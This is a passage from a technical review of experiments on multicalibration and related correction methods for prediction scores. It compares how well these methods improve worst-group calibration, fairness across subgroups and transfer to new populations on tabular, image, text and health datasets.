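| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Tumour present | 455,954 | 17 | 3,810 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | Comment is toxic | 447,998 | 13 | 8,448 |
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | Review is positive | 399,980 | 15 | 2,262 |

The experiments used a list of roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, leaving out any group with less than 0.5% of the records. Most groups of people are defined by one recorded trait or a combination of two, such as "married, age over 60". Where the records aren't about people, the groups are defined by features that could matter to someone relying on the predictions, such as which hospital a tissue sample came from or whether a review contains the word "book".

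Hansen and colleagues trained several kinds of model on each tabular dataset by ERM, and one or two large neural networks on each of the other datasets. They compared the models' original scores with scores corrected in two ways. The first was standard recalibration, which ignores groups. The methods included isotonic regression, Platt scaling (which passes every score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters) and temperature scaling (which has one parameter). The second was multicalibration, using either the 2018 algorithm or the game methods described earlier.

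For the tabular data, they also varied the share of training data held back for correction, up to all of it. For each multicalibration method, they picked the settings that gave the worst group the lowest calibration error on validation data, then evaluated those settings on a separate test set. Their main measure was the smoothed ECE of the worst group.

### Little to correct in tabular data

The results for MEPS, the smallest dataset, show the general pattern. The figures are worst-group smoothed ECEs.

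| Base model | Untreated | 2018 algorithm | Game methods | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

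The first three models were fairly well calibrated to begin with, and neither multicalibration method clearly improved them. The game methods lowered the neural network's error by 0.010, but its standard deviation across the five random splits was larger than that. The other three models had more room for improvement. Naive Bayes fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the 2018 algorithm, but isotonic regression got most of the way there, to 0.122, without using the groups at all. (The support vector machine started at a disadvantage, because Hansen and colleagues treated its yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0.)

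The column for the 2018 algorithm has the same value in every row, and its accuracy is 83.5% for all six models. The most likely explanation is that the winning setting held back all the training data for correction. That setting leaves no data to train a model, so the algorithm starts from a score of 0.5 for everyone and builds its predictions from the 14 groups alone. If so, the algorithm replaced naive Bayes rather than correcting it. Its accuracy is poor, since always predicting fewer than ten visits would be right for about 83.1% of the records, and the untreated neural network reached 86.4%.

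Something similar seems to have happened on ACS Income. The untreated neural network had a worst-group error of 0.058 and an accuracy of 81.2%. The version chosen for the 2018 algorithm had an error of 0.063 and an accuracy of 61.5%, when always answering "no" gives 58.9%. A nearly constant score can be well calibrated, so choosing a model by worst-group calibration alone may produce one that is hardly any use. A hospital choosing a model this way should also set a minimum accuracy.

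MEPS is also too small to reveal modest improvements. Its test set has about 2,200 records, fewer than 200 of them in the group aged 65 to 79. By the formula in the previous section, even a perfectly calibrated model could show a binned ECE of about 0.09 in a group of that size, which is close to the untreated neural network's worst-group figure of 0.106.

On Bank Marketing, ACS Income and Credit Default, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of the well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. HMDA was the exception among the tabular datasets. There, multicalibration lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues think the reduction was larger because ordinary training left larger calibration errors on HMDA, possibly because the task is harder.

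On HMDA, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to correction, but its accuracy was highest when 10% did. Choosing the split with the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2%, because the base model was trained on less data. This is consistent with the theorem that correction loses almost no accuracy, since the theorem takes the base model as given.

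Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups for each dataset, and their conclusions barely changed.

### Settings and reused data

Hansen and colleagues found that the results of multicalibration algorithms depend heavily on tuning. At least 15 different configurations of the game methods, counting the share of data held back as a setting, were each the best for some of the 30 combinations of tabular dataset and base model. Many configurations were no better than leaving the model unchanged. A full search took one to two hours per model on 100,000 records, and longer for images and text. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling have no settings to tune, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying them first and checking whether the worst group's error is then acceptable.

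Neither multicalibration method was clearly better on tabular data. They were statistically distinguishable in 24 of the 30 cases, and the 2018 algorithm did better in 17 of those. The game methods were less sensitive to their settings, but mostly because their results stayed close to the untreated model's.

Reusing the training data for the correction would avoid having to split it. But a neural network often fits its training data so closely that the algorithm finds no calibration errors there to correct, even if there are large ones in new data. In the experiments on HMDA, reuse worked about as well as holding data back for nearly every model, and it was better by 0.025 for the neural network corrected with the 2018 algorithm. But on Credit Default it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1, and it also did significant harm on MEPS and Bank Marketing. Nothing in the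 results would let a hospital predict whether reuse would work on its own data, so it would have to try both reusing data and holding some back.

### Larger gains on images and text

The results were more favourable for large neural networks trained on images and text. The 2018 algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments and did at least as well as the game methods in all six. The largest improvement was on Camelyon17, where the error of a vision transformer (a type of image model) fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy.

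Isotonic regression improved four of the six models and beat both multicalibration methods on one, a language model scoring toxic comments. That model's error was 0.060 untreated, 0.043 with either multicalibration method, and 0.032 with isotonic regression. For a network scoring Amazon reviews, isotonic regression lowered the error from 0.094 to 0.078. The 2018 algorithm lowered it to 0.047, but also reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

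These datasets are mostly much larger than the tabular ones, which may be why correction worked better. Hansen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data for a fixed task, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the type of data or model. They also shuffled the standard training and test sets of Camelyon17, so the test images came from hospitals also represented in the training data. The improvement from 0.07 to 0.02 doesn't show whether correction would help at new hospitals.

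### Why ordinary training might be enough

Some theorists had already argued that correction might be unnecessary. In 2019 Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt linked good predictive performance to calibration within groups. The basic reason, which also underlies the correction algorithms, is that scores that are all off by Δ in a group with a share s of the population add sΔ² to the average squared error. So if a model's squared error is within 0.001 of the best possible, the scores of a group with 20% of the population can't all be off by more than about 7 percentage points.

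Ordinary training again gives small groups little protection. Scores that are off by 40 percentage points in a group with 0.5% of the population add only 0.0008 to the mean squared error, so fixing them barely reduces the error that training minimizes.

Błasiok and colleagues proved a version for neural networks in 2023, the theorem mentioned earlier about networks with the lowest loss. If the best network of a certain size is miscalibrated for some group, and a small network can compute who belongs to that group, then adding the small network and a few nodes to apply the correction would lower the loss. The loss can't keep falling forever, so at some sizes extra nodes must bring almost no improvement. The best network of such a size must already be nearly multicalibrated for groups of this kind.

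The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible network for the whole population, whereas real training finds a reasonably good one for a sample. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem gives no practical procedure, because nobody knows how to minimize the loss perfectly over such a large class of networks.

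The tabular results of Hansen and colleagues fit the theory, because small neural networks were nearly as well calibrated in the worst group as corrected ones. But random forests and logistic regression did just as well, and the theorem doesn't cover them. For logistic regression there is a simpler explanation. Apart from the effect of regularization (a penalty that keeps the coefficients small), training makes the errors uncorrelated with every feature in the training data:

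Average of x_j · (Y − p(X)) = 0 for every feature x_j.

If x_j is 1 for women and 0 for men, this is exactly multiaccuracy for women. Many of the named groups correspond to recorded features, so logistic regression gets their averages right without any step designed to do so.

The results for images and text fit the theorem less well, because these networks were the largest in the study yet gained the most from correction. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the networks hadn't learned to recognise the groups of interest. That is plausible for Camelyon17, where the groups are hospitals and individual slides, because the network receives only pixels and would have to infer from them which slide an image came from. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for networks like these, so the results can't refute it, but they show that the theorem isn't a reason to skip the check.

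### Better methods or weaker base models?

Jin and colleagues responded to this work with a simpler correction method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their method fits a collection of small decision trees to a base model's errors. Each tree has at most two levels of splits, and each split uses either the base model's score or membership in a named group. Standard software can fit all the trees in a single run, without first rounding the scores to a grid.

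They prove that if one then rounds the scores in order to measure them, the size-weighted multicalibration error is at most

√(s + r),

where s is the amount by which a second run of the procedure could lower the squared error, and r is the amount by which rounding raises it. On a task of predicting income above $50,000, a second run lowered the squared error by only 0.0001. Rounding well-calibrated scores to ten levels adds roughly 0.0008, which gives a bound of about 0.03. The true s may be larger than the measured one, because the software doesn't find the best possible trees. Jin and colleagues found little gain from a second run on any of six tasks, but they also give an artificial example in which s is large.

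The experiments compared the method with regression boosting, the 2023 algorithm described earlier, and with a correction that aims only for multiaccuracy and needs just one linear model. The table gives worst-group smoothed ECEs. For regression boosting, it shows the best result from six grids, which slightly favors that method.

| Task | Untreated | Multiaccuracy only | Regression boosting | Tree ensemble |
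|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of skin lesion (image) | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comment (text) | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Age (photograph) | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Travel time to work | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The tree ensemble had the lowest error in five of the six tasks and almost tied for the lowest in the other. The simple multiaccuracy correction did surprisingly well on the three tabular tasks (two about income and one about travel time). It came close to the tree ensemble on two of them and beat regression boosting on two. For tabular data, getting each group's average right may provide most of the benefit.

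Jin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training often isn't enough. However, their models were weak before correction. For tabular data they used only linear models, and when predicting whether income exceeded $50,000, correction lowered the squared error from 0.183 to 0.143. The correction used only the score and about 50 group memberships, so such a large improvement means the base model had missed a lot of easily available information. The skin lesion model's squared error was 0.226 before correction, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a score of 0.5. These results show that correction can improve a poor model, which doesn't conflict with Hansen and colleagues' finding that it adds little to a good tabular one.

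How much correction appears to help also depends on the measure. On travel time, the uncorrected model's size-weighted multicalibration error was already so low that correction could improve almost nothing, which Jin and colleagues say partly agrees with the earlier study. On the same task, correction more than halved the worst-group smoothed ECE, which ignores group size.

### MCGrad on public data

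Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad, Meta's boosting method, on 11 tabular datasets. Five are the tabular datasets that Hansen and colleagues used, with the same named groups, and the other six are census tasks with between 0.6 and 3.2 million records. Tax and colleagues used logistic regression as the only base model and compared MCGrad with isotonic regression, the 2018 algorithm and the tree ensemble of Jin and colleagues. They measured the largest D/σ in any group, once across the named groups and once across a very large set of groups generated by combining features.

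| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Tree ensemble | 11.9% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad did best on the generated groups for 10 of the 11 datasets, and each of the other methods increased the error on three or four. But the comparison was uneven because MCGrad could use all the features that define those groups, while the tree ensemble and the 2018 algorithm received only the short list of named groups.

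On the named groups, MCGrad's competitors had the advantage, because only they were given the groups used in the evaluation. MCGrad still had the lowest error on 5 of the 11 datasets, while the tree ensemble had the lowest on 3. Hansen and colleagues had left open whether correcting for a richer class of groups would also help the few groups someone cares about. These results suggest that it can, at least with a simple base model and a lot of data.

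The 36% reduction from the 2018 algorithm seems to conflict with the finding that it does almost nothing for logistic regression. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because D/σ grows with the size of the test set. The census datasets are large enough that errors can noticeably raise D/σ while making little difference to a smoothed ECE. On MEPS, by contrast, the untreated model's largest D/σ over the generated groups was only 3.9, about what 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups would show by chance, so no method could have improved much on it.

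MCGrad also lowered the logistic regression's overall log loss by 10.4% on average. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with multicalibration, because MCGrad fits boosted trees to all the features, and boosted trees can pick up interactions that logistic regression misses. Tax and colleagues didn't include boosted trees trained directly on the outcome, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would remain with a stronger starting model.

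They also tested a version of MCGrad limited to one round. On six of the datasets, its worst-group error was more than twice that of the full method. The full method ran for 20 to 35 rounds on some of the largest datasets. Jin and colleagues gained almost nothing from a second run. The findings are compatible because one round of MCGrad does much less fitting than one of their runs. By default, a round fits only 94 small trees and takes small steps, so it stops well short of the best fit.

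### Augmentation and very small groups

Holding back data does the most harm when a group has few members. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, compared correction with data augmentation, which adds artificial training examples and needs no held-back data. They trained neural networks on 80 tasks, predicting employment and income in ten US states over four years. Their longest list had 81 groups defined by race and disability, and as many as 55 of them each held less than 0.25% of the population.

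Mixup, the simplest form of augmentation Halevy and colleagues tested, replaces pairs of training examples with weighted averages of their features and outcomes. Fair Mixup, a variant, pairs members of a minority group with other people, balances the training data between them and adds a penalty for unequal treatment. Halevy and colleagues scored each method by averaging its percentage reduction in the worst calibration error and its percentage gain in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people with and without the outcome.

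With the full list of groups, Fair Mixup did worse than ordinary training by this score, and plain Mixup did slightly better. The 2018 algorithm, using a quarter of the training data, did better than either, and combining it with Mixup worked best. In the employment tasks, the worst calibration error averaged 0.674 with ordinary training, 0.559 with the 2018 algorithm and 0.526 with the algorithm and Mixup together. Balanced accuracy fell from 82.4% with ordinary training to 82.1% with the algorithm alone and 81.6% with the combination.

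Errors as high as 0.67 reflect the measure more than the networks. Halevy and colleagues measured the largest error across all combinations of group and score range, and their smallest group averaged about 28 people per dataset before they split the data for training and testing. Many combinations must contain only one or two people in the test set. If the only person in a range has a score of 0.35 and has the outcome, the error there is 0.65, however good the score was. A drop in the largest error is therefore weak evidence that a method treats small groups better.

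The results for a single large group are easier to interpret. When the list contained only disabled people, who number about 26,000 in an average employment dataset, correction raised the error from 0.121 to 0.161. In the income tasks, it raised the error from 0.109 to 0.147. This agrees with the tabular results of Hansen and colleagues, in which correction could make an already well-calibrated neural network worse.

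### Correction with incomplete labels

A hospital may have a register of confirmed cases but no reliable information on who among its other patients has the disease. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that it can still measure calibration in a group if it has an unlabelled sample of all patients and knows the overall rate of the disease. Write π for that rate. The size-weighted error of a group g at score v is then

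π · Pr[g(X) = 1, p(X) = v | Y = 1] − v · Pr[g(X) = 1, p(X) = v].

The first term needs only the confirmed cases, and the second needs only the unlabelled sample. Take the 1,000 patients with a score of 0.30 from the first section. Of the 300 cases, 80 belong to group A, so the first term is 0.3 × 80/300 = 0.08. Group A has 200 of the 1,000 patients, so the second term is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. The difference is 0.02, which matches the earlier figure. The result is sensitive to the overall rate, though. If the hospital thought the rate was 27% instead of 30%, the difference would be 0.012.

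Futami and Ishida tested this on four of the tabular datasets from Hansen and colleagues, with the same six kinds of base model, and hid labels to imitate incomplete records. Estimates from the incomplete labels mostly agreed with those from full labels. The main exceptions occurred when the only data were positive cases, each with a probability attached. Those probabilities came from another model, whose errors carried over into the estimates.

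Their experiments with full labels nearly repeat the original study. Over 240 runs, correction didn't always lower the multicalibration error, even when they picked the best of three methods using validation data. They attribute this partly to base models whose errors were already small. Models trained on incomplete labels started with larger errors, and correction helped them more. Platt scaling was again highly competitive, especially on overall calibration.

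Standard recalibration can also make calibration much worse. In one census experiment by Guy and colleagues, which predicted whether households have a laptop, Platt scaling raised their scaled worst-group measure M from below 0.05 to about 0.4, while isotonic regression lowered it to less than 0.04. Platt scaling also raised the error for the whole population to nearly 0.4. The method includes a constant that should at least match the average score to the outcome rate, so an error this large suggests that the fit failed. Checking the recalibrated scores on new data would reveal the problem immediately.

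### What a named list can settle

These experiments can show whether correction improves a particular model on particular groups. When the uncorrected model is well calibrated overall and the data are tabular, correction has usually helped little for named groups of reasonable size. It has helped more with poorly calibrated models and with several large image and text models. A hospital can run the same comparison on its own records, ideally including isotonic regression.

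Results for a short list of named groups don't carry over to a rich class of groups. When Tax and colleagues switched from named to generated groups in the MCGrad benchmarks, the ranking of methods changed, and the tree ensemble's average improvement dropped from 51% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues didn't test generated groups because they limited themselves to traits someone might plausibly want to protect.

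None of these experiments measured what happens when someone acts on the scores, and worst-group calibration is a poor substitute for measuring it. On ACS Income, the version chosen for the 2018 algorithm came within 0.005 of the untreated neural network on worst-group calibration error, but it misclassified 38.5% of people, compared with 18.8% for the untreated network.

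## Experiments on the theory's stronger claims: rich classes, new populations and new decisions

The theory's weakest claim is calibration for a short list of named groups. The theorems also cover classes of groups too large to list, populations that supplied no training data, and decisions that nobody anticipated during training. Experiments on these stronger claims are more scattered than the benchmark of Hansen and colleagues, and they measure different things, from false positive rates to errors in population averages.

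### Error rates across combinations of traits

Kearns and colleagues wanted to know whether fairness gerrymandering happens in real data or only in toy examples like the one with blue and green people. They trained linear classifiers on four small datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Outcome to predict | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High rate of violent crime | 18, all about race |
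| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 (race, income, age, gender) |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 (including age, gender and alcohol use) |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 (age, race, gender) |

Each row in Communities and Crime is a US community, not a person. The group class contained every group that a linear rule can define, where a linear rule selects the rows whose weighted sum of protected attributes is above a cutoff. The goal was rich subgroup fairness for false positive rates, with each group's gap weighted by the group's size, as before.

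The training method is a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of mistakes and penalties, where the penalties come from groups the auditor has already found. The auditor then looks for the group with the largest violation under the average of all the classifiers so far. Both players use a heuristic in place of a learning oracle. They fit one linear regression to the loss from answering yes and another to the loss from answering no, and give each person the answer with the lower predicted loss.

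On Communities and Crime, the largest violation the auditor found fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005. If the group's members without the outcome make up a tenth of the data, the gap in false positive rates shrank from 26 points to less than 5. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%, which is about 80 more misclassified communities. On Student, the violation fell to zero and the error rate rose by about 2 points.

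For comparison, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers under ordinary constraints, which equalize false positive rates only across groups defined by one attribute at a time. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers left much larger violations in the rich class than classifiers trained under the rich class's constraints did. So gerrymandering does arise without anyone intending it. On the fourth dataset, Law School, the ordinary constraints did nearly as well. Having few protected attributes does not by itself explain this result, since Law School has four and Adult, which showed a large gap, has three.

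Part of the gap may come from the treatment of continuous attributes such as age. The ordinary method can't handle these, so Kearns and colleagues split each one at its mean. The rich class also includes groups defined by other cutoffs, so some of the violations may involve a different age cutoff rather than a combination of traits.

The heuristics worked unevenly. The algorithm converged after a few thousand rounds on the Law School dataset, but was still oscillating after about 180,000 on Adult. In a few cases, a classifier trained under the ordinary constraints was slightly better on both accuracy and subgroup fairness, which could not happen with perfect oracles. Even where the algorithm did not converge, it produced a range of classifiers to choose from.

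A heuristic auditor can also miss the worst group, which would make a classifier look fairer than it is. To check for this, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured the violation directly in 400 groups. At first the largest violation was 0.028, and communities with many white and few black residents were the most likely to be wrongly labelled as violent. After about 1,300 rounds, no group had a violation above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but searching over 18 attributes is much harder.

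The most serious limitation is that Kearns and colleagues measured every result on the training data. They wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour rather than how well its results generalize, but the datasets are too small to assume that the results would hold on new data. For example, a group in Student might include 20 students without the outcome, about 5% of the data. If their underlying false positive rate is 30%, the rate in a new sample of that size will typically differ from it by about 10 points. Multiplied by those students' 5% share of the data, that is 0.005, which is larger than the gap between the rich-class result's violation of zero and the 0.002 that the ordinary constraints achieved at best.

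The theory guarantees little at these sizes. The sample-size bound from the first section grows with the flexibility of the groups and the classifiers. For Communities and Crime, with 18 protected attributes and 128 features, the bound for estimating every violation to within 0.005 is nearly 6 million rows, ignoring constants and logarithms. Actual performance is usually much better than such worst-case bounds, as Kearns and colleagues point out, but only a test on new data can show by how much.

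### Correcting a model without group labels

A rich class could also help when nobody has recorded the traits that matter. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Multiaccuracy* with a model that predicts gender from photographs. They trained it on more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, and it was 98.4% accurate on that collection. It was much less accurate on other collections of faces, especially for women.

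Their correction method, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the model's outputs and a small labelled sample. It first splits people by the model's original yes-or-no answer, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes. It then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a simple auditing model to the current errors, once for everyone and once for each half.
2. Find which of the three fits correlates most strongly with the errors, and stop if the correlation is below a threshold.
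3. Otherwise, shift the predictions in the direction that fit suggests.

For the faces, the auditor was a ridge regression on a compressed numerical description of each image. It was not given anyone's race, and gender was used only as the label the model had to predict. Kim and colleagues compared the method with retraining the last two layers of the original network on the same sample, which requires full access to the model. The table shows classification error rates on LFW+a, which is mostly male and mostly non-black, and on PPB, the more balanced set from the Gender Shades audit.

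| | Original model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a, black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| PPB, darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB, darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

The improvement for darker-skinned women in PPB is large, but the test set had only 415 people. About 88 of them were darker-skinned women, and the model's mistakes in this group fell from 35 to 11. The correction used 855 labelled faces. Retraining with that many did at least as well for every group in PPB, but the correction did better when there were fewer labelled faces.

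Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" theorem for groups the auditor checks, but it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further tolerance. They call this bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice, but the error rate for men more than quadrupled in both collections. In a sample of 6,880 faces with the same mix of women and men as LFW+a, the correction would prevent about 170 mistakes on women and cause about 135 on men. The paper reports that correction lowered the overall error rate from 5.4% to 4.1%, but its separate rates for women and men imply 4.9% after correction.

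A second test used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Kim and colleagues removed race and gender from the data, trained a neural network on 27,145 people, corrected it using 3,017 others and tested it on 15,060 more. The error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7% overall, and it fell for all four combinations of race and gender. But the largest group, white men (63% of the sample), gained the most. Their error rate fell from 24.9% to 18.3%, while the rate for black women fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%.

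An improvement of that size from 3,017 records suggests that the original network had missed patterns a small decision tree could find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of their initial models may explain some of the gains. Their comparison was also weak, because they trained a separate network for each of the four groups on the correction data alone, which left roughly 145 records for black women.

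A third test used 60 features of 40,000 real people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and an invented disease whose relation to the features differed by age and sex. The original network was wrong for 36.8% of older women, the smallest of the four groups. Correction lowered this to 26.5%, again without giving the auditor anyone's age or sex, and error rates fell in the other three groups too.

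All three tests measured classification errors. They do not show whether the corrected scores were calibrated, or even whether each group's average score matched its outcome rate, as multiaccuracy requires.

### When the features hide the group

Multiaccuracy Boost could help darker-skinned women without labels identifying them because a photograph carries that information. Their error rate ended at 12.5% when the auditor used the general-purpose image description, and at 17.0% when it used the gender model's own second-to-last layer instead. A network trained only to recognise gender may discard details, such as skin colour, that an auditor needs.

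Ye and Li studied the same issue with simulated data, where the truth is known. They generated a numerical outcome from five continuous features and two yes-or-no traits, which they called gender and ethnicity. The traits shift the outcome by 0 for white women, −0.7 for white men, 0.8 for black women and 0.5 for black men. Someone who can't see the traits has to make the same prediction for a white man and a black woman whose other features match, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.75 for one of them.

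Ye and Li then applied multicalibration boosting to a linear model and a random forest, using three kinds of auditor. A constant auditor shifts all scores in a range by the same amount, a linear auditor fits a weighted sum of the features, and a tree auditor can split on combinations of features. Without a list of groups, the constant auditor had little effect, while the linear and tree auditors greatly reduced the average bias in the four groups. When the two traits were also hidden from the auditors, none of the three made a noticeable difference. With a list of the four groups, even the constant auditor lowered the bias, though it did little for overall accuracy. Dividing the scores into more ranges made little difference.

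In the simulation, the random forest also often had a lower squared error than the linear model but a larger bias within groups, so accuracy is a poor guide to which model needs correcting. Like the logistic regressions in the previous section, a linear model with gender and ethnicity among its features automatically gets the averages for men and for black people right, while a random forest is not guaranteed to.

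Hansen and colleagues left open whether correcting for a rich class helps the few named groups that someone wants to protect. The MCGrad benchmarks suggest that it can when the base model is simple, and Ye and Li's linear and tree auditors had the same effect on simulated data. Both results depend on features that reveal group membership, and neither shows whether correcting for a rich class would improve a strong model.

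### Populations that supplied no outcomes

The face experiments applied a model to new populations, but they used labelled examples from those populations. The transfer theorem is stronger because it requires no outcomes from the new population. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim and colleagues compared this approach with propensity score reweighting, the standard method.

Reweighting starts by pooling records from the old population (the source) and the new one (the target), in equal proportions, and estimating the probability e(x) that a person with record x came from the source. Analysts usually fit e with logistic regression. Each source record then gets the weight

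(1 − e(x)) / e(x).

In an equal mixture of the two hospitals from the earlier example, a member of group A comes from the first hospital with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which gives the weight of 3. Reweighting requires the source hospital's labelled records for every new target. A target hospital can use a multiaccurate predictor without seeing those records, which helps when privacy rules prevent sharing them.

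Kim and colleagues tested the two methods on US health surveys, including the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. They found the single predictor was competitive with reweighting, even though reweighting was tailored to each target. Ye and Li summarize this study and their own later study of survival times, and report that multicalibrated predictors matched reweighting and often beat it, overall and within subgroups.

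Performing about as well as reweighting is a relative standard. If the relation between records and outcomes differs between the source and the target, both methods can be wrong by a similar amount, and a comparison between them would still look like a success. A hospital needs an estimate close to the true average, and researchers can measure its error only where the target's outcomes are also recorded.

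Ye and Li simulated a harder kind of shift, using target populations built from curved regions and uneven weightings of two continuous features. The correction method had no information about these targets. Tree auditors substantially reduced both the average bias and the squared error on them, while constant and linear auditors helped little. This agrees with the theorem, which requires the class to contain a function close to the weights that turn the source into the target. Step-like trees can approximate a curved region much better than a straight line can. Ye and Li suggest designing the auditor around the expected shifts when the analyst knows them, and using trees otherwise.

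The simulated shifts changed only how common each kind of person was, not how features relate to the outcome. They therefore test whether the method can represent a complicated shift, but not whether it still works under the changes in treatment or record-keeping that would come with a real hospital.

### One score, several decisions

A multicalibrated score is also supposed to serve purposes chosen after training, such as making yes-or-no decisions that satisfy a fairness constraint like similar false positive rates across groups. The method in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and related methods retrain a classifier many times to meet such a constraint. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) instead proposes training one score and then changing only the cutoffs.

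A simplified version of the calculation shows why retraining becomes unnecessary. Suppose that a mistake of either kind costs 1, and that false positives carry an extra penalty λ in a group whose false positive rate is too high. By the same threshold rule as for the phone calls and nurse visits, the best decision for a member of this group with probability p is to answer yes when

p ≥ (1 + λ) / (2 + λ).

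Without a penalty the cutoff is 0.5, and with a penalty of 0.5 it is 0.6. The algorithm raises or lowers the penalties until the constraints are approximately met. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a cutoff that reflects all the penalties that apply. Each round only applies new cutoffs to existing scores, whereas the earlier "fair reductions" method trains a new model each round.

The experiment used census records from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. The algorithm quickly converged to a classifier that approximately satisfied the constraints. The scores came from ordinary gradient-boosted trees, which don't guarantee multicalibration. The result is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on an existing model, but it provides little evidence about whether multicalibrating the scores first would have improved the decisions.

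Omniprediction is a broader claim, covering every loss function in a large family. A direct test would be to train a single predictor, choose several losses afterwards, and compare the predictor's decisions with those of a model trained separately for each loss. Ye and Li made this kind of comparison for one loss, squared error. In their simulation, multicalibration boosting improved on the uncorrected model, but traditional boosting, which is designed only to minimize squared error, did slightly better still. They attribute the gap to the extra requirements of multicalibration, and found that it could grow when they divided the data into many small cells.

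This result does not contradict the theorem, because a boosted model can be better than anything in the benchmark class. But it shows that an organization may give up some performance by using one score for every loss. If it will only care about one loss and has plenty of data, training for that loss directly is a natural baseline.

### More than two outcomes

The benchmarks on named groups all used yes-or-no outcomes. Hansen and colleagues planned to study outcomes with more categories later, and expected multicalibration to do no better there because it needs much more data. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, 2026) avoid this data requirement by limiting their guarantee to a list of decisions fixed in advance.

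Utility calibration starts with a utility for each decision, a number that measures how good the result is once the outcome is known. The predicted utility is the average utility implied by the model's probabilities. Among people whose predicted utility lies in a given range, the average predicted utility must match the average utility they actually get. This match can also be required separately within each group of people.

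Their paper deals with errors that cancel between stages of a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that 50 of 100 seriously ill patients will survive and that 25 of those survivors will recover fully. In fact 60 survive and 25 recover fully. If a decision's utility depends only on the number of full recoveries, the model predicts that utility correctly. But it underestimates survival by 10 percentage points, which would mislead a doctor who looked only at the survival forecast. It also predicts a 50% chance of full recovery among survivors, when the actual rate is about 42%.

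Futami and colleagues arrange the outcomes in a tree and measure the error in utility at each branching point before adding the errors up. Their correction method, HUC-Boost, finds a branching point with a large error and changes the probabilities only there. They compared it with UC-Boost, which corrects the total error. On simulated data with eight outcomes and three decisions, both methods lowered the error in total utility by similar amounts. UC-Boost left errors at individual branching points however much data it had, while HUC-Boost reduced those errors too.

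They then ran two larger tests on real data. One used SUPPORT2, which contains records of seriously ill hospital patients, with five possible outcomes and nine utilities based on choices between medical actions. The other used iNaturalist, where the task is to sort photographs into 30 species and the utilities measure whether the answer is right at five levels, from biological class down to species. They used six kinds of base model and five random splits, with separate data for training, correction, choosing settings and final testing.

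HUC-Boost substantially lowered the branch-level errors on test data in both cases. Running temperature scaling first lowered them further and meant HUC-Boost made fewer corrections. This fits Hansen and colleagues' advice to try standard recalibration before more elaborate methods.

The uncorrected models were trained only on the training portion, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the correction data for training would have worked better. Futami and colleagues also fixed the decisions beforehand, so they didn't test decisions chosen later. They add that accurate predictions of utility don't by themselves guarantee that the decisions are the best available.

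### Upper limits that hold in every group

Some users need a limit rather than a probability, such as the number of days within which 90% of patients in every ward go home.

Multicalibration methods produce such limits by replacing the squared error with the "pinball loss", which penalizes the two directions of error unequally. For a 90% limit, each day by which a patient's stay exceeds the limit adds 0.9 to the loss, and each day by which the limit exceeds the stay adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when exactly 90% of stays fall within the limit. Ye and Li describe two existing algorithms of this kind. BatchGCP gives each group its own adjustment and adds up the adjustments for a person who belongs to several groups. BatchMVP makes a separate adjustment for each combination of group and predicted limit.

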